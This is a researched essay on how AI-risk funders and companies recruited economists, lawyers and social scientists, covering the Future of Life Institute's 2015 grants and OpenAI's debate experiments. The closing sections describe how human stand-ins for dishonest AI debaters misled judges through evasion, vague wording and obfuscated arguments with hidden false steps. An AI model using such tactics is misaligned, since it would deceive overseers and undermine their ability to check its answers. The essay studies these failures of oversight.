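# How funders and AI companies recruited economists, security experts, lawyers and social scientists to study AI risk

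## Which came first, the questions or the people?

Researchers who work on AI risk study how artificial intelligence could cause severe harm, and what engineers, companies and governments can do to prevent it. The risks include AI systems escaping human control, people using AI to design biological weapons, and military or economic change too fast for institutions to adapt to. Most of these researchers call their work "AI safety", though the term has no settled definition. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the simplest definition, which covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, fits poorly with how the field's own researchers and organisations talk.

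The AI ethics community concentrates on matters such as bias, discrimination and the transparency of AI systems. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* distinguishes it from the neighbouring community of donors, researchers and organisations that worry about catastrophe, including human extinction, but acknowledges that the two share many concerns. Since 2015, donors who fear catastrophe, AI companies and, more recently, a British government institute have paid economists, security experts, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists to work on AI risk. It matters whether these people brought new questions with them or came because someone was already paying for answers. A hundred economists deciding on their own that AI risk deserves their time would be some evidence about the risk, but if a foundation had advertised for them, their presence would be better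 evidence of the foundation's priorities.

### A field outside the universities

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, an AI more capable than people at any cognitive task. By 2005 the institute had turned to the danger such a system might pose. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute to study threats to human survival. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which drew largely on ideas from the two institutes, brought the subject to a wider public. Campos and Schiff report critics' complaints that only a minority of the institutes' members had a background in technical AI research. Those members nevertheless wrote most of the early influential articles. The terms they coined, including "alignment" (making an AI system act in accordance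 with human values), outlasted the technology they had in mind.

Universities mostly kept their distance. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared academics' attitude to the suspicion one feels towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She was interviewed for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article in Transformer about how this separation affected the field. The article argues that researchers who worried about AI built a parallel system with its own training programmes and donors, and with web forums in place of journals. The system is fast, which matters to people who expect dramatic change within a few years. It also puts funders and researchers in the same few buildings in the same few cities, where, the article argues, a few ideas can come to dominate the field's priorities and groupthink can pass for truth.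 The article relies on interviews and a handful of striking personal and institutional links, and does not count how common such links are. It discloses that the largest funder in the system it criticises is also Transformer's main funder.

That funder is Open Philanthropy. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and claimed in the announcement that its early grants "jumpstarted" the field (Coefficient Giving, 2025). *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, the funder's own history of its AI work by Berger and Oehlsen, dates the start to 2015, when few other philanthropists took an interest. In 2016 the staff put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or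 more, defining it as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That same year Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority, and called the cause an outstanding opportunity for a funder in its position.

Campos and Schiff put the funder's total giving to the field at $330 million by 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports annual giving of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and puts the likely figure for 2026 at more than $1 billion, with $352 million committed in August alone. The organisation directed just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025 (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*), so about a third of that year's money went to AI safety.

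Coefficient is by far the largest donor. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest built from public figures and guesswork, lists eleven funders and credits Coefficient with about $400 million in 2025, against $60 million for Longview Philanthropy and $35 million for a fund backed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. On those figures, which count some money twice, Coefficient supplied about 70% of the total. That may change soon, because the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a 26% stake in OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 on health, jobs, communities and what it calls AI resilience, as Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported. Philanthropic and company money have also mixed from early on. Forbes India's *Change agents* records that Tuna and Moskovitz put $30 million into OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017 through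 their foundation, and that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021.

### Four accounts of the same growth

A field's agenda here means the set of questions that its funders, laboratories and leading researchers treat as worth paying for. On the newcomer-first account, people from another discipline arrived and put new questions on that agenda. On the agenda-first account, the questions were already there, and funders or companies looked for people to answer them. They usually do this through a commission, which offers money or a job for work on a question the payer has stated. A commission can be a grant, contract, prize, fellowship or post. Many start with a request for proposals, a public call in which a funder names topics and invites researchers to apply for money to study them.

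Funders do commission work on a large scale. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invited people to found new AI safety organisations, advertising "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study of the community, lists prize competitions and AI forecasting, along with web forums and research papers, among the ways members developed and spread their core ideas. In a smaller example from computer science, mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network compute, became fashionable in AI safety. Transformer reports that student demand for advisers then pushed some university language researchers towards it. Saphra and a co-author explained the attraction in a 2024 paper: "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

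A third account is that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought in both the people and the questions. Campos and Schiff describe a large influx of talent and public attention afterwards, and over the same period Open Philanthropy rapidly raised its spending on AI policy. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in AI safety, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Counts of people or grants over those years therefore partly reflect the release of ChatGPT.

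Influence may also run in both directions. A funder poses a question, the people it pays raise a finding or concern it had not considered, and the funder changes its next round of grants. Feedback here means a change in what a funder or company asks, funds or does that follows from its recruits' findings or concerns.

The growth of the field cannot by itself show which of these accounts is correct. Suppose, for example, that five economists work on AI risk in 2019 and publish four papers, and that by 2025 there are sixty economists and fifty papers. Two of the original five may have written an essay on wages that led a foundation to build a programme around it. Or the foundation may have listed the question in 2018 and spent the next six years advertising for economists. It could also be that neither had much influence on the other, and that economists who had ignored AI began to write about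 it after a chatbot came out, the same winter that the foundation raised its budget. Or the foundation may have commissioned a paper on economic growth, the economist who wrote it pointed out that the answer depended on who would own the machines, and the foundation made ownership the subject of its next request for proposals. All four histories produce the same totals, so a graph of the two numbers rising together fits each of them equally well, and more years of the same data would not help to distinguish them.

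### Four tests

Dates, drafts and the wording of calls are better evidence. Four tests based on them apply to each of the eight cases that follow: the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, social scientists who tested AI debate, security experts at think tanks, lawyers, economists who study explosive growth, prizes and forecasting tournaments, philosophers at the Center for AI Safety, and the economists and legal scholars whom AI companies hired. The table gives the answers expected under each account.

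| Test | Newcomers first | Agenda first | Outside event | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the question in print before the payer approached the recruits? | No | Yes | Sometimes, with little work on it before the event | The early questions were, the later ones were not |
| Who worded it? | The recruits | The payer | Either, or people outside both groups | The payer at first, then the recruits |
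| Would the recruits have worked on it unpaid? | Yes | Mostly not | Yes, after the event | Some of them |
| Did the payer's later questions change because of the recruits? | Yes | No | They changed because of the event | Yes |

Print is the firmest evidence of the four, since a dated web page or call for proposals does not depend on anyone's memory. But it leaves out the conversations grantmakers have with researchers before publishing a list of topics, and a researcher may have suggested half the list. Funders can also approve grants before anything is published. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the money twelve days after the first conversation. A historian who wants to know whose idea the institute was will have little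 evidence besides what a few people said or wrote to each other before and during those twelve days.

Whether the funder or the researcher came up with a question depends on how specific the question is. Berger and Oehlsen recall that in the early years the funder did not know, for instance, whether tighter regulation of AI would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them, so it left grantees substantial room to pursue what they thought promising. When a funder chooses the topic and lets grantees define their own studies, both can fairly claim the question. A funder settles much less by naming a discipline in a call than by naming a hypothesis, so the wording of the call matters more than its existence.

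Nobody can directly observe whether people would have done the work unpaid. Campos and Schiff use a researcher called Alice to illustrate reasoning common among the field's donors. The effect of her grant is the difference between how far her line of research advanced and how far it would have advanced had she not pursued it. If ten other teams were pursuing the same line, that difference may be small. Informed people disagree about such effects. Some critics hold that the $30 million for OpenAI helped the company speed up AI progress; defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over its approach to safety. For individual recruits, indirect evidence includes what they had published before the money came and whether they carried on after it stopped. Studies of grants in other sciences also give some idea of how readily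 researchers respond to funding.

The tests can give different results for the same person. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, resigned from Google in 2023 because he was concerned about the risks of AI, and no funder had to prompt that concern. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been writing about AI as a danger to humanity for many years, so Hinton brought great authority to a question that others had already raised.

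### When recruits already agree

The fourth test, whether the recruits changed the payer's questions, looks like the most direct measure of influence. It is weakened by selection, which means choosing recruits who already share the payer's view, because their later agreement then shows little about the question.

Suppose 20 of every 100 economists think a certain AI risk is serious, and a funder hires ten economists, all from that 20 percent. If nine of the ten report that the risk is serious, their report will look like the view of economists in general. Ten economists drawn at random would have included about two who thought so at the outset. If the funder then keeps the same questions, that doesn't show it ignored the newcomers, because it had hired nobody likely to object. A change of questions is just as hard to interpret. A funder already moving towards a new topic will tend to hire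 people who favour it, so when the topic appears in the next funding call, the recruits will seem to have introduced it.

Funders and employers in AI safety are in a position to select people who already share their views. Coefficient usually finds its grantees through its own research rather than through open applications, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Transformer lists former staff of Coefficient and of two closely related organisations among the employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models. It also quotes the head of a small research team who found it much easier to take on people he already knew. None of this proves that a given recruit held those views beforehand, but it makes the recruit's writings from before the grant better evidence on that question than anything written after it.

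### Where funders get their questions

Even if the tests show that a question came from the funder, the funder also got it from somewhere. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, listed the risks of advanced AI first among the subjects on which his views had shifted. He had initially guessed that the relevant experts had good reasons not to worry. He dropped that guess as he got to know machine learning researchers, saw how they received Bostrom's book and heard reports of a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. His change of mind mattered a great deal because Open Philanthropy had deliberately designed its process to give major weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers. The largest funder's agenda can therefore be traced in part to a philosopher's book, and philosophy was itself once new to AI. Economics was also an early influence. Campos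 and Schiff trace the donors' habit of asking what would have happened without a grant to the movement's roots in academic philosophy and its taste for economic methods.

The newcomer-first account is true of every question about AI risk if traced back far enough, since someone was at some point asking each one without being paid to. The account is therefore informative only with a date attached. For each case, it is useful to compare the questions the payer had already asked when it approached the recruits with those it asked afterwards. It also helps to know who drew up the payer's list. If an economist on a foundation's staff wrote the call that brought in twenty other economists, "the payer worded it" is correct but omits the most interesting part, which is that an economist did the wording.

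The people who joined the field early also influenced who was recruited later. Campos and Schiff observe that the field framed AI risk from the start as a technical problem for researchers to solve, whereas climate and animal welfare campaigners had framed theirs as social problems. They add that this kind of framing affects whose expertise seems relevant. A funder who sees AI risk as an unsolved computer science problem, for example, has no obvious reason to recruit a lawyer.

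### Topics, methods and conclusions

Newcomers can change a field's methods and conclusions without changing its main question. Around 2015 and 2016, influence in AI safety passed from MIRI's circle to a group that included Karnofsky and the machine learning researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. They ran experiments on real AI systems and thought the technical problem was more tractable than MIRI did, but the central question was still how to keep a very capable AI aligned with human aims. Similarly, an economist might apply a growth model to a funder's question and conclude that the funder is wrong. That adds a method and a conclusion but not a new topic, though an unwelcome conclusion can lead to one.

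Open Philanthropy's best-known defence against the charge of insularity is its policy of funding people who disagree with it and with each other. Berger and Oehlsen give two examples. The first is a pair of papers on whether language models help people make biological weapons, both by groups the funder had supported. One found that models could help people with little or no laboratory training to develop new pathogens, while the other, from the think tank RAND, found no substantial increase in the risk of an attack. The second example is an essay contest that gave its top prize to a paper strongly challenging the funder's own thinking. Both examples show tolerance of disagreement and count against the cruder versions of the selection argument. But the two biology papers disagree about the answer to a question that was already among the funder's concerns, and the contest asked for essays on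 a subject the funder had chosen.

Coefficient Giving has been fairly candid about what it fails to ask. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it concedes that it and Good Ventures provide a large share of the field's philanthropic money and that other donors could correct their "blind spots". As an example, it says it was slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile. A smaller, independent fund partly filled that gap in the meantime.

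## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

The Future of Life Institute organised the first public competition for academic research on AI risk, and Open Philanthropy ended up paying for part of it. The institute, a Boston nonprofit, was founded in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark as president and Jaan Tallinn among its founders. At the very start of 2015 it held a three-day conference in Puerto Rico for 79 people, and Tallinn paid the costs. Karnofsky heard about this conference while he was changing his mind. According to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), the conference led to an open letter in favour of research on keeping AI beneficial, which drew more than 8,600 signatures, and to a document describing the research the organisers had in mind.

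The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and the heads of AI research at several large companies, and their agreement persuaded Elon Musk to pledge $10 million. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes him: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." The institute announced the gift on 15 January and published its request for proposals a week later. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) lists deadlines of 1 March for short initial proposals and 17 May for full proposals, which were by invitation only. Nearly 300 teams applied, requesting a total of $105 million. On 1 July the institute named 37 winners, about one applicant in eight, and promised them roughly $7 million. The longest grants ran from September 2015 to August 2018.

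A notice of the competition in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, listed public policy, law, ethics and economics among the eligible fields. The institute gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial "even if it comes to greatly supersede current capabilities". Work on a near-term problem also qualified if solving it was likely to be an important step towards that goal.

### Who wrote the list of questions

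In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the questions that the institute hoped to fund. Stuart Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Daniel Dewey was then a research fellow at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. None of the three came from economics or law, but their short-term list opens with economics. They ask which jobs machines will take over and in what order, how wages will change, which markets AI could disrupt, how taxes, schooling or a basic income might help people who lose out, and whether GDP would still be a good guide for policy. Under law and ethics, they list liability for self-driving cars, the moral trade-offs such cars must make, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the professional duties of computer scientists.

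"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" has a long-term list about AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks, with four technical headings: verification, validity, security and control. Economics and law have their own headings only in the short-term list, but the institute gave priority to funding long-term work. The economics headings also omit the possibility that AI could cause explosive economic growth, which Open Philanthropy later paid economists to study.

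Economists and lawyers took part as commentators. Russell and his co-authors thank 18 people by name for feedback on the first version, among them the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the law professor Ryan Calo and James Manyika of McKinsey's research institute. They also relied on published work by economists and lawyers. Their discussion of displaced workers draws on *The Second Machine Age*, a 2014 book by Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, and they mention Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission. The questions were therefore in print before anyone applied for the money, as the agenda-first account predicts, but some had been in print before the institute existed. Russell, a computer scientist, and his co-authors, one of them a physicist, had collected the questions from other disciplines and then advertised for people to answer them.

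Five of the people thanked later won grants: Thomas Dietterich, David Parkes, Francesca Rossi, Bart Selman and Heather Roff. Russell also won one, the largest of the ordinary project grants. Together, the six received just under $1.2 million, about 18% of the money. All but Roff were computer scientists.

Roff, then at the University of Denver, had written about the ethics of war. Russell and colleagues cite two of her earlier papers when they ask how to define "meaningful human control" over weapons. The institute then gave her $136,918 for a project with that phrase in its title. She had also commented on their draft, so she probably helped to word the question the institute paid her to study.

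### Where the money went

Nine of the 37 winning projects fit headings from the economics, law and ethics parts of the document.

| Heading in the priorities document | Winning project | Leader's field | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for managing adverse effects | Tax and subsidy policy in the transition to a fully automated economy (Michael Webb, Stanford) | Economics | $76,318 |
| Labour market forecasting | A one-day summit on AI and the future of work (Moshe Vardi, Rice) | Computer science | $69,000 |
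| Other market disruptions | AI threats to the financial system (Michael Wellman, Michigan) | Computer science | $200,000 |
| Liability and law | Liability for harm done by autonomous agents (Peter Asaro, The New School) | Philosophy | $116,974 |
| Autonomous weapons | Meaningful human control of weapons (Heather Roff, Denver) | Ethics of war | $136,918 |
| Professional ethics | A code of ethics for AI research (Michael Wooldridge, Oxford) | Computer science | $125,000 |
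| Machine ethics | Three projects on building ethical principles into AI systems (Vincent Conitzer, Duke; Francesca Rossi, Padova; Daniel Weld, Washington) | Computer science | $675,000 |

These nine projects received about $1.4 million, or 21% of the $6.7 million in grants on the institute's full list. (The institute has elsewhere given the total as $6.5 million and $7.1 million.) The institute had included social and ethical questions among its research topics, but it mostly funded computer scientists to answer them. They led six of the nine projects and received about three-quarters of the $1.4 million.

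The clearest recruits from other disciplines were Webb, Roff, Asaro and the Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach, who received $180,000 for a series of workshops. Their four grants came to $510,210, or 7.6% of the total. Bostrom, who received $1.5 million for a research centre on AI policy, is not counted here because he was hardly a newcomer, as his book had helped to bring AI risk to funders' attention. Including his grant would raise the share to 30%. Webb, the only economist among the project leaders, received 1.1% of the total, and no professor of law led a project. Few economists and lawyers may have applied, or the reviewers may have preferred other proposals. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the rejected proposals are confidential.

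The match between headings and winners is weaker evidence than the table suggests, since almost any philosopher's proposal would have fitted under "machine ethics". The summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* are stronger evidence. Webb's project addressed a tension in public finance. Technological progress depends on human effort, which heavier taxes discourage. But as machines replace workers, the state needs more revenue to support those who have lost their jobs, who could eventually be a majority, and must raise it from those still earning. Advances in technology may therefore lead to taxes that increasingly discourage further advances. Webb proposed to work out the best path of taxes and subsidies through this transition, and said this would directly answer "how we maximize the societal benefit of AI", which is nearly the wording of the priorities document.

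Asaro proposed to study who should pay when an autonomous program causes harm, since its makers may be unable to predict its behaviour and the program is not a legal person. His abstract also borrows from the request for proposals, describing systems that "supersede current capabilities", a phrase from the institute's statement of its funding priority.

Webb and Asaro both extended Russell and colleagues' questions towards the more distant future. Russell and colleagues had asked about liability mainly for self-driving cars and drones, and Asaro extended the problem to any artificial agent that acts without supervision, including shopping assistants. Webb took a question about jobs from the short-term list and asked it about an economy with hardly any jobs left. They may have thought the interesting part of the problem was in the longer term, but the institute had also announced that it would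 favour applicants who looked further ahead.

### What Open Philanthropy added

Open Philanthropy's staff followed the competition closely from the start, intending to contribute if good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that they saw it as the first set of grants expressly intended for mainstream academic work on AI safety. The institute had $6 million to award, but Musk's terms required it to spend $2 million a year for three years, so it could not fund one-year or two-year projects without leaving part of the budget unspent. After the first round, Open Philanthropy's staff concluded that the institute would have to reject a number of promising proposals, and they feared that talented academics who were rejected would drop the subject. In about May they told the institute to expect at least $1 million, and in late June they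 settled on $1,186,000.

Open Philanthropy also hoped that contributing money would give it a say in the selection, and it did. Dario Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers, joined the review panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believed that none of the ten would have advanced without him.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimates that about eight of the 37 winners had been below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six of these eight projects had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. In 2015 the staff had thought it very unlikely that the institute would have funded the eight without the extra money. By 2017 they were less sure, since the institute might have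 kept some of them by trimming other grants. The staff did not name the eight, to avoid harming anyone's reputation, so it is impossible to say whether the money brought in any economist or ethicist.

The review also covers the competition as a whole. Dewey judged four projects particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition. Open Philanthropy thought it somewhat likely that at least some of the six projects on policy and strategy would have gone ahead anyway, and unlikely that it would have wanted to fund them directly. Webb's, Roff's and Asaro's projects were probably among those six, since few of the winning titles concern policy.

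Another eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or time. Open Philanthropy thought that they, too, were somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects without the competition. One recipient was probably AI Impacts, a project that studies when advanced AI might arrive and what would follow. It was already running, and Bostrom's institute had given it $8,700 to last until September 2015 (Grace 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). The Future of Life Institute's $49,310 paid for another year of work.

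These judgements are tentative, because Open Philanthropy had not evaluated the projects in depth and expressed low confidence in most of its conclusions. They also came largely from people with a stake in the result. Dewey had helped to write the list of questions and run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy as its programme officer for AI risk, and the institute's staff read the review before publication. By then the institute credited the competition with 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended, but those totals do not measure how much of the work was new.

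### Old work under a new name

By 2017 Open Philanthropy had grown more concerned about researchers who presented work they would have done anyway as AI safety research. If this was common, the grants changed researchers' work less than the similarity between the priorities document and the winning proposals suggests, since applicants can easily copy a funder's wording. The grants were also small. Many projects received about $60,000 a year for three years, which Open Philanthropy estimated would not cover the cost of one graduate student.

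Earlier work by Roff and Asaro suggests that they were already interested in autonomous machines before the grants. Roff had written papers on the control of weapons in 2013 and 2014, and Asaro had published an essay in 2008 on whether a war fought by robots could be just. They would probably have continued to write about autonomous machines without the institute's money, though Asaro might not have written about liability for systems far more advanced than those of 2015. The competition is more likely to have drawn Webb towards AI risk, but Webb's grant was only $76,318.

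Brynjolfsson, an economist who won no grant, may have done more than the grant winners to spread the subject within economics. After the success of the January letter, he organised another on AI's effects on the economy, which collected more than 1,000 signatures, including five from Nobel laureates. He sat on the institute's scientific advisory board and had been writing about automation for years, so he was neither an outsider with a new concern nor an academic drawn in by funding.

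The Future of Life Institute told applicants that it expected later competitions to focus on whichever areas proved most successful, and it kept back $4 million of Musk's gift for them. But the changes of mind in Open Philanthropy's review had little to do with what economists or ethicists found. They concerned relabelled research, the inconvenience of paying for three-year projects one year at a time, and the influence of well-known academics on government funders. In August 2015 GiveWell had welcomed the breadth of the winning proposals, citing those on economic impacts and autonomous weapons. Less than two years later, Open Philanthropy doubted that it would have paid for the policy projects itself.

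The competition may have had more effect on the questions other funders asked. A programme director at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for including language similar to the institute's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy also suspected that the competition was linked to a military research programme on AI systems that can explain their decisions, but had no specific evidence. The foundation's call and the military programme were both for technical research.

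## Social scientists called in to test AI debate, from OpenAI to the UK AI Security Institute

The Future of Life Institute had invited proposals on almost any way of keeping AI beneficial, but OpenAI's appeal to social scientists in February 2019 was much narrower. One of OpenAI's ideas for making powerful AI systems safe was to have two of them argue in front of a person, and it wanted experiments on whether people could tell which side was right. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made a similar appeal with more money and a longer list of disciplines. Geoffrey Irving, a machine learning researcher, was involved in both appeals.

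### How debate is supposed to work

Developers often train AI systems by asking people which of two answers is better and rewarding the system for the kind of answer people prefer. This fails when a task is too complicated for people to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that a second AI system should help by arguing against the first. The two systems take opposite sides of a question and make short statements in turn, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The systems train by playing against copies of themselves, as Go programs do.

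Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) illustrates AI debate with a choice of holiday. A traveller asks where to go, and one AI debater proposes Alaska while the other proposes Bali. The debater for Alaska objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. If the exchange ended there, Alaska would win. But the debater for Bali replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Its opponent has nothing to add, so Bali wins. They could have argued about the heat, the flight or the cost instead, but the traveller doesn't need to hear every objection, because a skilled debater chooses the one most likely to succeed. If that one fails, the others would probably have failed too.

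The theoretical case for debate rests on an analogy with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can settle any question for which someone can supply a short proof, a class of problems called NP. By hearing a debate between two perfect players, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. It includes, for example, working out who would win a game of Hex on a very large board.

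Irving and colleagues tried a toy version of debate with images of handwritten digits, using a program rather than a person as the judge. The judge could see only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits without help and 88.9% when two debating programs competed to convince it.

### The doubt about human judges

The 2018 paper acknowledged that success in practice would depend on "empirical questions about humans". In November of that year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* stated one of these questions more precisely, asking whether people could judge a debate accurately if the debaters were better than the judges at persuasion and deception. Both papers came out before OpenAI advertised for social scientists.

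Irving and Amanda Askell, then his colleague at OpenAI, focused mainly on the judge. They thought debate would amplify a judge's existing tendencies. A prejudiced judge who is willing to drop a prejudice once someone points it out should become fairer, because one of the debaters stands to gain by pointing it out. A judge who likes to have prejudices confirmed would become less fair, because the debaters would learn to confirm them. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability. They did not know whether most people are above it, and admitted that the threshold itself was only an intuition.

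AI systems could not yet argue well enough in ordinary language for a direct test, so Irving and Askell suggested having people take their place. Two people would debate, one of them told to lie, and a third would judge. The experiment needs no machine learning, but its questions must be chosen carefully. Each question needs a right answer that the experimenter knows and the judge doesn't. The wrong answer has to be plausible, the judge must be able to check some facts, and neither debater should be able to prove the whole case in a single statement. The debaters also have to lie well, or the honest side will win for reasons that would not apply to a machine. These requirements conflict, since people who know enough physics or law to argue an interesting case may be poor liars.

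Early debate experiments at OpenAI had already run into problems. In one game, an honest and a dishonest debater both saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew and, at the end, one pixel revealed by each side. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could spoil the test by giving each side 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because describing a picture is quicker than inventing one. In another trial, on a question in theoretical computer science, the layperson who watched the whole debate chose the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed.

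Irving and Askell concluded that a background in machine learning was not enough to design such experiments. They named experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology as relevant fields, and neuroscience and law as neighbouring ones. On the same day, OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) advertised full-time research posts.

The paper listed a much broader range of disciplines than its proposed research needed. Most of its seven questions are about how well people judge without training, whether their skill carries over from one subject to another, and whether practice or teamwork improves it. Irving and Askell hoped to find "superjudges" much as Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting had found that some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals. An experimental psychologist could have started on this work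 at once, but there was little for an economist who had never run an experiment or a political scientist who studied parliaments. The paper did foresee a need for many social scientists, but only if developers one day had to recruit and train thousands of judges, and in 2019 the demand came from one line of research at one company.

### Who ran the experiments

An OpenAI team called Reflection-Humans ran debates between people in the second half of 2019. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) names Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving as the main researchers. The credits do not give anyone's discipline, so it is hard to tell whether the advertisement recruited any of them. Irving and Christiano had co-written the 2018 paper. Barnes had been research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist, according to a 2021 interview with her about debate on AXRP, a podcast on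 AI safety research.

The team began with a study similar to those in social psychology. Debaters exchanged statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to show the transcripts to large numbers of online workers. It would then compare the workers' accuracy with that of people who had seen no arguments and people who had seen one explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed through the task. The team then tried intelligent, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, and the results were still unreliable.

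Barnes and colleagues therefore gave up statistical comparisons and aimed for a judge to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes' reading. They would run a debate, see how the liar had won, change the rules to prevent it and run another. This was much faster, and was closer to how security engineers test a lock than to how psychologists study judgement. It also made a talent for dishonest argument more useful than the ability to design a large survey.

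Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that need little mathematics but a good grasp of concepts. One question was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The liars first succeeded by evading questions, either pretending not to understand them or answering with questions of their own. The team responded by dividing the debate into rounds. Each debater made a few claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with a single disputed objection. Eventually the dispute would be narrow enough for the judge to settle.

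Dishonest debaters then took advantage of vague language. Arguments were limited to 250 characters, so a debater could use a loose phrase in the first round and later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent wrote the disputed statement, with no knowledge of what came later. The judge can then see whether the copy and the current debater contradict each other. A developer can easily save copies of an AI debater at each step, but the team was working with people and had to approximate this, for example by having two people play each side. In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can handle from the class PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, and it also seemed to help in practice.

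### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Cross-examination does not defeat a liar whose argument is so long that nobody, including the liar, can find the mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem and explain it with an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a number that nobody had factored when they wrote. Suppose the debate is about whether it has any factors. The honest debater cites a mathematical test proving that it does, though the test does not reveal what they are. The liar picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor smaller than X and none larger. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without finding the factors. The liar can then reply that the honest debater's proof must also contain an error that nobody can locate.

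Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to fool a judge, since the two arguments look so different. They worried more about their physics puzzles because, as far as they could tell, a liar could construct an obfuscated argument for every one. The liar starts with a claim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar argues that this claim implies the answer, then supports the claim with another of the same kind, and so on. After many steps, the liar is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

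Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check ten at random. The judge will find the false step 1% of the time. Otherwise the judge will see ten sound steps, as in an honest argument. If 300 of the steps were false, ten checks would find at least one about 97% of the time. Debate can therefore still establish a conclusion if the argument for it is short, or if the conclusion holds unless many steps are false.

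This was a considerable retreat from the original hope that a judge could follow one path through an enormous argument and trust the rest. Barnes and Christiano now thought that the arguments might have to be small relative to the computation used to train the system, and that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments that small or that robust. For example, years of experience may give an expert good reason to be 90% sure of something, but the expert may be unable to set out the reasons in steps that a layperson could check.

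Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect debating might require more computation than any real debater has. The new finding was that people arguing in plain English could create such situations repeatedly, in ways that were hard to tell from honest argument. This supports the 2019 paper's claim that experiments with people could expose faults before machines could debate. But the fault had little to do with judges' psychology, since a perfectly rational judge with time to check only ten steps would miss the false one just as often as a biased judge. Barnes and Christiano thought their next approaches were better suited to machine learning experiments or theory than to further experiments with people.

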